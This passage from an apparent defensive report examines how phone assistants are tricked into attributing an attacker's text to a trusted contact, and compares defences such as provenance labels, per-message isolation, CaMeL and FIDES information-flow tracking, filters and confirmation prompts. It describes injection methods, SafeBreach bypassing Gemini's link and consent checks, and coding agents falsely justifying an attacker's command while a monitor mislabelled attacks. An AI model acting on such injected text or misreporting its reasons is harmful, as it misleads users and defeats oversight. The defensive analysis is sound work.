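These measures generally stop spoofed names, miss hijacked accounts, and help with misattributed messages only if the assistant passes on the verified identity unchanged. There are exceptions in the first two columns.

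| Measure | Spoofed name | Hijacked account | Misattributed message | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPF, DKIM and DMARC | Catches a forged address, but not a false display name | No | Only if the assistant keeps the verified address | The sender's company and the mail provider |
| Warning on unverified senders | May reduce clicks; the evidence is weak | No | Only if the assistant relays the warning | Mail provider or app maker |
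| Registry of text names | Catches unregistered business names, but not people or plain numbers | No | Only if the assistant keeps the carrier's label | Regulator and carriers |
| Verified business in RCS | Stops strangers from using a business's verified profile | No | Only if the assistant keeps the verified profile | Google or the carrier, then the app maker |
| Hiding strangers' profile names | Yes, if the reader notices an unknown number | No | Only if the assistant keeps the number | App maker |
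| Key verification | Yes, for contacts Marta has checked | Sometimes, if the key changes | Only if the assistant keeps the link to the checked contact | App maker and the two contacts |

Protection against spoofed names has more gaps than expected. Every measure leaves the thief another way to use Helen's name, such as setting it as a display name or texting "it's Helen" from an ordinary number. Key verification, however, works somewhat better than expected against hijacked accounts.

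Sender checks do not prevent misattribution. Every check can correctly confirm that a blind forgery came from a stranger's account, because the model adds Helen's name only afterwards. If Helen has a verified account, her verification also makes the forgery more credible.

Much of the evidence about who sent a message is lost before it reaches the assistant. Android's standard template for conversation notifications has no field for the result of a sender check. Apps show that result on their own screens, for example as a tick in an RCS chat or a question mark in Gmail. An assistant that works from notifications may therefore receive the same plain name whether or not anyone verified it. The maker of the operating system could add a verification field, but app makers would then have to fill it in.

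The labels from text registries are an exception, because the carrier replaces the sender's name. Gemini would presumably announce a message from "Likely Scam", since the notification contains no other sender name. In Australia, though, all unregistered names become "Unverified". If a dentist and a thief both text Marta under unregistered names, the assistant receives two messages from one sender in one conversation, and a summary could easily combine them.

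## Measures in the assistant: how it attributes, reads out and acts on messages

A phone can store a correctly verified name for Helen and still give Marta the wrong name, because the model writes the name as part of its answer. The most direct remedy is to stop the model from writing names.

### Letting software name the sender

Suppose Marta asks for her new messages while driving. Ordinary software could take the sender's name from the notification and announce "Message from Helen Ward" in a voice that the phone uses for nothing else. The language model would then supply only a summary, in a second voice, and the original message would be one tap away on the screen. If Marta wanted the exact words, the software would send the text to the speech program without involving the model.

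This design is a proposal. Gemini didn't work this way when SafeBreach tested it in 2025, since a stranger's text could change the name it announced. Google attributed its fix to a better classifier, so it is unclear whether the model still writes the name. Apple's written notification summaries seem closer to the proposal, because each appears under the name of the app that sent the notification. But a summary can be wrong even when the name is correct, which is how a false news story came to appear under the BBC's name.

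An error in a summary can be very hard to notice. Chang and colleagues give the example of an injection that makes an agent report an invoice total as $50 instead of $500. The agent still produces the summary its user asked for, with only one number changed.

Software that supplies the name therefore solves only part of the problem. If the model reads all the waiting messages together, a stranger's text can still alter the summary of Helen's message, and the software will announce the false request under her real name. To prevent this, the assistant would have to summarise each message separately, without showing the model any of the others.

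| Design | Who supplies the name | What a stranger's message can change |
|---|---|---|
| One model reads everything and writes the announcement | The model | Any name and any summary |
| Software adds names, but one model reads all the messages | Software | The summary under Helen's name |
| Software adds names, and the model reads one message at a time | Software | Only the summary of the stranger's own message |
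| Software reads out the name and the exact text | Software | Only the stranger's own text |

Developers can already isolate messages like this. *The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) describes a small programming language for agents in which a program can copy a conversation, put one question to the model, and discard the copy. In one example, a model extracts postcodes from three addresses, and no address can affect the answers for the others. An assistant could handle Marta's messages in the same way, provided that each copy starts without any messages in it.

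Isolation uses more model calls and rules out some useful summaries, such as "three people want to move the meeting". The assistant could still offer these if software listed everyone whose text went into them. Marta might then hear "From Helen, Tom and an unsaved number" and at least know that a stranger had contributed.

None of this helps with spoofed names or hijacked accounts, because the name is already misleading when it reaches the assistant. A stranger can also mention Helen in the message itself. Marta would then hear "Message from an unsaved number", followed by "Helen wants the client accounts before noon", and would have to give more weight to the first part than the second. Reading out the sender in a different voice from the message might help her do that, but nobody seems to have tested whether drivers notice the difference.

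### Labels that the model has to respect

A less drastic approach is to let the model read everything but tell it where each piece of text came from. *Caging the Agents* (Maiti, 2026) describes the security of nine AI agents at a healthcare technology company. They run on OpenClaw, the same software as Ash, the agent that mistook a stranger for its owner.

In Maiti's design, software wraps each incoming message in a "trusted metadata envelope", a provenance label that records the sender's identity, the channel, the time and the route. The sender can't write to the envelope. Under the agent's instructions, the model relies only on the envelope to judge a message's origin and authority. A second label marks everything an outsider could have written, including display names and quoted messages, as untrusted. If Ash had received an envelope with the researcher's permanent account ID, it would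 have had a good reason to ignore the display name "Chris".

Maiti reports that the labels made agents less likely to follow injected instructions, but doesn't say by how much. The company was still working towards the design that included the full framework, although all nine agents already had the written rules. Maiti calls the framework the most brittle of the design's four layers because it depends on the model following instructions. The other three isolate the agent's software, keep passwords out of its reach and restrict which servers it can contact. These three don't depend on how the model interprets a message, but none of them would correct a false sentence spoken to Marta.

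Models can also react to labels in unexpected ways. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gave models claims such as an approval for an expense payment. Each claim was true in one version of the task and false in another, but the model saw identical text in both and couldn't tell them apart. The experiment measured only how the label changed the model's willingness to act.

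In one test, when a label showed that an authenticated sender had delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 acted on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often, and its rate for true claims rose by about as much. In another, a label that verified the sender's identity without granting any authority cut the share of false claims that Nemotron 3 Super acted on from 50% to 0%, but the model also acted on far fewer true ones. The same label made no difference to Claude, which never acted on the false claims, or to Llama 4 Maverick, which nearly always did. A developer who adds "verified" to Helen's messages can't assume the model will treat the word as Marta would.

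### Does resistance carry over to a new channel?

*TRACER* (Mishra, Lahlou and Lukas, 2026) tested whether a model that resists an attack in one channel also resists it in another. A small model, Qwen2.5-3B, first solved a school maths problem. The researchers then showed it misleading text, presented as a follow-up message, a retrieved document, a tool's output or a message from another agent. An attack succeeded if it turned a correct answer into a wrong one.

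Mishra and colleagues trained six versions of a model to resist attacks in follow-up messages. Against these versions, such attacks succeeded 18% of the time, but the same text succeeded 53% of the time when it arrived as a document. Each figure comes from 960 attempts, so chance can't explain the gap. The original model was also more vulnerable to documents (65.5%) than to follow-up messages (41.4%). The researchers suggest that a document looks more authoritative, though its formatting and position also differ.

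Training the model on documents instead reduced the success rate of attacks in documents from 65.5% to 6.1%. But about 26% of attacks still worked when they came as tool outputs or messages from other agents. Training on both documents and tool outputs gave the lowest average success rate across all four channels for a model of this size, 13.9%. Attacks designed around the defence also succeeded more often, 23.8% of the time, against the model trained on documents.

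The percentages are weak evidence about Gemini, because it is far larger than these models and wrong maths answers are very different from wrong senders. But the pattern resembles Google's experience. Google's defences after the calendar attacks didn't stop injected text that arrived in notifications. A vendor that has tested its assistant against malicious emails should test texts, calendar entries and shared documents separately.

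### Tracking where data came from

Some systems enforce provenance labels outside the model. Debenedetti and colleagues introduced one of the best known, CaMeL, in 2025. As *CaMeLoT* (2026) explains, CaMeL divides the work between two models. The first receives the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out, without reading any untrusted text. The second reads the untrusted text and extracts values from it, but can't use tools or give the first model instructions. Software labels every value with its sources and permitted readers, and checks the labels before it allows an action.

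Microsoft researchers built a similar system called FIDES, which Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, describe. One kind of label in their framework lists everyone who could have written a piece of data. When the system combines data, it also combines the lists:

*{Marta} ∪ {Helen} ∪ {unsaved number} = {Marta, Helen, unsaved number}*

Suppose Marta tells her agent, "If Helen has asked for the client accounts, send them to her." Two messages are waiting. Helen's says that she is running late. The thief's, from an unsaved number, contains an injection that attributes a request for the accounts to Helen. With these labels, FIDES could handle the task as follows:

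1. Software fetches the messages and labels their texts {Helen} and {unsaved number}. The sender fields come from the phone, so they count as trusted.
2. FIDES hides both texts from the model that plans the task. The planner can see who wrote, but not what they wrote.
3. The planner passes Helen's text to a second model, which has no tools, and asks whether it requests the accounts. The second model can answer only yes or no. It answers no, and the agent sends nothing.
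4. If the planner carelessly passes on both texts, the thief's message might change the answer to yes. That answer would carry the label {Marta, Helen, unsaved number}.
5. Before any upload, software checks that Marta accepts requests for these files from everyone on the label. The unsaved number fails, so the upload doesn't happen.

A second rule, on confidentiality, requires everyone who can open the destination folder to have permission to read the accounts, so the software would also reject a folder that belongs to the thief. This rule gives some protection even if the thief has hijacked Helen's account and the request passes the first check because its label is {Helen}. It fails if the thief asks for the files to go to Helen's own folder and can open that too.

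The example depends on reliable labels. In their tests, Costa and colleagues used only "trusted" and "untrusted", and treated a whole type of data, such as the text of all emails, as untrusted if any attack in the benchmark used it. Under that rule, Helen's genuine request would fail as well. Costa and colleagues note that DMARC could authenticate senders' addresses, which would let a system trust some emails more than others. In *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents*, Narisetty, Kore and colleagues (2026) consider labelling the part most likely to fail in practice, and note that FIDES treats data as trusted if someone forgets to label it.

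FIDES also allows an exception that would be risky for Marta. Its policies can let a yes-or-no answer trigger an action even if the answer came from untrusted text, because a single word can't carry an injected command. That makes sense for deciding whether an email contains a meeting request, but if the question is whether Helen wants the accounts, a false yes is enough for the thief to get them.

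### How much usefulness does tracking cost?

Costa and colleagues tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of simulated tasks that researchers often use to study prompt injection. A basic agent carried out 152 of the attackers' goals. With policy checks switched on, both it and FIDES carried out none, but they differed in how many ordinary tasks they could still complete with GPT-4o.

| Agent | Email, calendar and file tasks | Slack tasks |
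|---|---|---|
| Basic agent, no policy checks | 75.0% | 93.3% |
| Basic agent, policy checks | 37.0% | 20.0% |
| FIDES, policy checks | 59.0% | 47.6% |

The basic agent lost so much because a single untrusted email restricted everything it did afterwards. FIDES avoids some of this loss by keeping the email's text out of the planner's input. A stronger model, OpenAI's o1, used the system better and completed more tasks, so part of the loss should shrink as models improve.

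Later test results differ on the drawbacks of these measures. Choi and colleagues used GPT-5.2 and 108 attacks that supplied false data, such as a false sender, instead of instructions.

| Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond the model's own training | 49.1% | 86.5% |
| Unpredictable codes attached to genuine field names | 28.7% | 83.3% |
| Progent, which checks each action against a set of rules | 22.2% | 81.4% |
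| CaMeL with strict tracking | 0% | 36.5% |

Strict tracking stopped every attack, but the agent could do less than half of its usual work. CaMeL's normal mode let through 23.1% of attacks because a programming error removed labels when the second model extracted values. Narisetty and colleagues quote CaMeL's own evaluation, in which it completed 77% of tasks, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens.

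These tests used different models and policies, so there is no single figure for how much CaMeL reduces task completion. The results of Garby and colleagues suggest that the strictness of the checks matters a great deal. CaMeL completed half as many of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on as with them off. Their own agent, whose checks are always on, completed about as many as CaMeL did without checks, and resisted all but two of 1,296 attacks. That is the most encouraging result so far, though banking tasks may not be a good guide to how well the agent would handle messages.

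*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) found that CaMeL needs a description of each tool's output in advance, because the planner has to write its program before it receives any data. Reading messages should be an easier case, because notifications already have a predictable structure, with a sender, a text and a time.

Many of the tasks people give a mail assistant don't require it to follow instructions in the mail. Costa and colleagues sorted AgentDojo's tasks by whether the right sequence of actions depends on what the agent reads. It did in only 5% of the email, calendar and file tasks, compared with 43% of the Slack tasks. "Summarise my last three emails and send the summary to Tom" involves the same steps whatever the emails contain. The steps for "Do whatever Helen asks" depend on Helen's message, so an assistant that ignored every request in a message couldn't do it. Narisetty and colleagues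 call tasks like this the deepest open problem in the field, since the usual answer is to ask the user for approval.

### When the user performs the action

All of these systems check an agent's actions before it takes them. A forged spoken request bypasses them because Marta uploads the accounts herself, in an app that has no basis for blocking the upload.

Removing all the assistant's tools would do nothing to stop this attack and could remove a safeguard, because the assistant could no longer do the upload itself under a policy that might have blocked it. Costa and colleagues treat replies to the user as inconsequential, so their system, FIDES, checks its policies only before it uses a tool. Narisetty and colleagues say that CaMeL explicitly excludes attacks that only change text, and they warn that this gap will grow as people act on more of what agents write.

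The same assumption affects how researchers count successful attacks. When Costa and colleagues reviewed the attacks that AgentDojo had recorded as successful, one reason they excluded an attack was that it had changed only text. Narisetty and colleagues found that a small model never carried out the attacker's goal in AgentDojo's email and calendar tasks, even with no defence. The model mostly read and summarised. The attacker's goal was an action, such as forwarding a security code, so a forged sentence in the summary wouldn't have counted as a success.

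Data-flow tracking could cover what the assistant says if developers treated speech as an action. Costa and colleagues mention that their system could check policies at other points, and Choi and colleagues extended CaMeL's policies to the agent's final answer. In Marta's case, the rule could be that anything the assistant attributes to Helen must come only from text labelled {Helen}. A sentence influenced by the thief's message would have the unsaved number in its label, and the software would block the assistant from speaking it under Helen's name. Summarising each message separately enforces the same rule more simply.

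### Filters and model training

Vendors' deployed defences rely heavily on models that resist prompt injections and classifiers that detect them. Both have improved, but neither offers a guarantee. Narisetty and colleagues, who work for a company that builds a competing kind of defence, quote OpenAI as saying that prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". They also cite research by Nasr and colleagues in which attackers who adapted to 12 published defences beat most of them more than 90% of the time.

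A blind forger needs only one text that works, and Anthropic's figures for Claude Opus 4.5, a 2025 model, show how much repeated attempts help. In coding tasks, an adaptive attacker succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63.0% with a hundred. If every attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, the attacker would succeed within a hundred attempts 99% of the time, so some tasks seem to have been much harder to attack than others.

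False alarms limit how strict a filter can be. Suppose an assistant reads a million notifications, ten of them forged. If its filter catches nine of the forgeries but also flags one in a thousand genuine notifications, it will flag about 1,000 genuine ones, or about 111 for every forgery it catches. Hiding every flagged notification would make the assistant unreliable.

The assistant could instead stop summarising a flagged message and have ordinary software read it out word for word, with the sender's real number. Wrongly flagging a message would then add only a few seconds of listening, so the vendor could use a much more sensitive filter. This too is a proposal, and it works only if the flagged text stays out of the context for every other summary.

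Google also checks links. SafeBreach found that Gemini wouldn't open addresses that Google's Safe Browsing service classed as unsafe or unknown, but SafeBreach still got a harmful redirect past the check. A site's reputation also doesn't show who sent the link.

### What a confirmation prompt should show

An assistant can ask the user to confirm before it sends a message or opens a window. Siri, for example, repeats a dictated reply before sending it. This lets Marta catch a misheard word, but hearing her own reply won't correct her belief that she is replying to Helen.

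Google's check on Gemini had a subtler weakness. SafeBreach inferred that the check compared the user's last reply with Gemini's last question, to see whether a "yes" plausibly authorised the action. The attack worked because the question Gemini had recorded wasn't the one the user had understood, so the user's genuine consent was to something other than the action.

To avoid this, software outside the model could write the approval prompt from the action itself: "Upload client-accounts.xlsx to a folder owned by an account you haven't saved?" The assistant would speak and display the same words, and accept a reply only to that question. The prompt needs these details because people can't judge an action from the model's account of it. Choi and colleagues found that coding agents asked for approval before running an attacker's command, but justified the command by saying that a trusted colleague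 had suggested it, which the agents mistakenly believed. In a separate test, a monitoring program referred 14 attacks to a human for review and gave the right reason for only one of them.

HAT-Lab's participants often overlooked even alerts that interrupted their work, and frequent prompts probably make this worse. If Marta is asked to approve 40 actions a day for 250 working days, and one of those 10,000 requests is forged, she has to catch that one.

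Liang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *SIEVE*, try to reduce the number of prompts. Their system first uses fixed rules to check whether an action fits the user's request. If the rules can't settle it, the system calculates a score, with each input between 0 and 1:

*score = 0.1 × relevance + 0.7 × necessity + 0.1 × source reliability + 0.1 × (1 − risk)*

One defence scores the actions an agent proposes, using a language model to judge how necessary each one is for the user's task. It approves actions that score 0.8 or more, blocks those at 0.5 or below, and asks the user about the rest. On one benchmark, 19 of 320 attacks succeeded (5.9%), compared with 33.1% without a defence, and the agent still completed 97.5% of ordinary tasks.

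These weights offer little protection against false senders, because the source's reliability can change the score by at most 0.1. Sharing a file has a risk of 0.7 in this system. Suppose a forged request from Helen rates 0.8 for relevance and 0.9 for necessity, since Marta has told the agent to send Helen what she needs. With a completely unreliable source, the score is 0.74, and the agent asks Marta. If the model rates necessity at 1 instead, the score rises to 0.81, and the agent shares the file without asking. A hard rule about who may request the accounts would be safer than a small deduction for an unreliable source.

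In all 19 successful attacks, the user had told the agent to follow instructions in an email, a calendar event or some other source, and the attacker had replaced those instructions completely. The agent could not tell from anything it saw what the original instructions had been, and Liang and colleagues point out that the user might not know either. To find out, somebody would have to ask the person who wrote the original instructions.

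### Making it easy to phone Helen

An assistant could offer this second-channel check itself. After reading out a request for money, files or login codes, it could add, "Do you want to call Helen first?" Software would take the number from Marta's address book, never from the message. This is another proposal, but it suits a driver well because phones can already call contacts by voice.

The offer shouldn't follow every message. A call is worthwhile if the expected loss it prevents is greater than its cost:

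*chance that the request is fake × loss if it is > cost of the call*

Suppose a call takes $2 worth of Marta's and Helen's time and always exposes a fake. If losing the client accounts would cost $50,000, Marta should call whenever the chance of a fake is above 1 in 25,000. If a false message about a late start would cost $20, she should call only if the chance is above 1 in 10. The assistant can therefore decide when to offer a call mainly from what the message asks for, without having to detect the forgery.

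For an agent, software can make the second check compulsory. Zhu and colleagues define an "authority cut" as the smallest number of independent people whose credentials a thief would have to compromise to authorise a false claim. The cut is one if Helen alone can approve an upload, and two if the rule requires any two of Helen, Marta and the finance director. In their experiments, Nemotron and Llama requested an action without valid approval in 52.1% and 54.2% of trials, respectively. The software that checked the approvals blocked all of these requests, as its design guaranteed.

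A valid approval from a hijacked account still passes, as Zhu and colleagues also showed. Requiring a second person's approval helps only if the thief can't also approve on that person's behalf. In Barracuda's simulation, the attackers could approve on the chief executive's behalf.

### Limiting what the assistant reads

The remaining option is to keep risky messages out of the model's context. The existing notification settings for Gemini and Siri do this only crudely, because anyone who relies on spoken messages has to give them up for at least one whole app to exclude a few strangers.

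A more precise setting would exclude messages from senders who aren't in the user's address book. The assistant would announce "One message from a number you haven't saved" and leave the text unread until Marta could look at it. A blind forgery sent from a stranger's account would never reach the model. Google already lets users ask Gemini for messages from a single contact, but this protects them only if software selects the messages before passing any to the model.

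The rule wouldn't stop a thief who has hijacked the account of someone Marta knows, and a stranger in a shared group chat might get through if the assistant treats the whole group as a known contact. It would also delay messages Marta wants, such as those from a courier, a new client or a hospital. If software reads these messages out word for word, she can hear them in the car without giving their text to the model.
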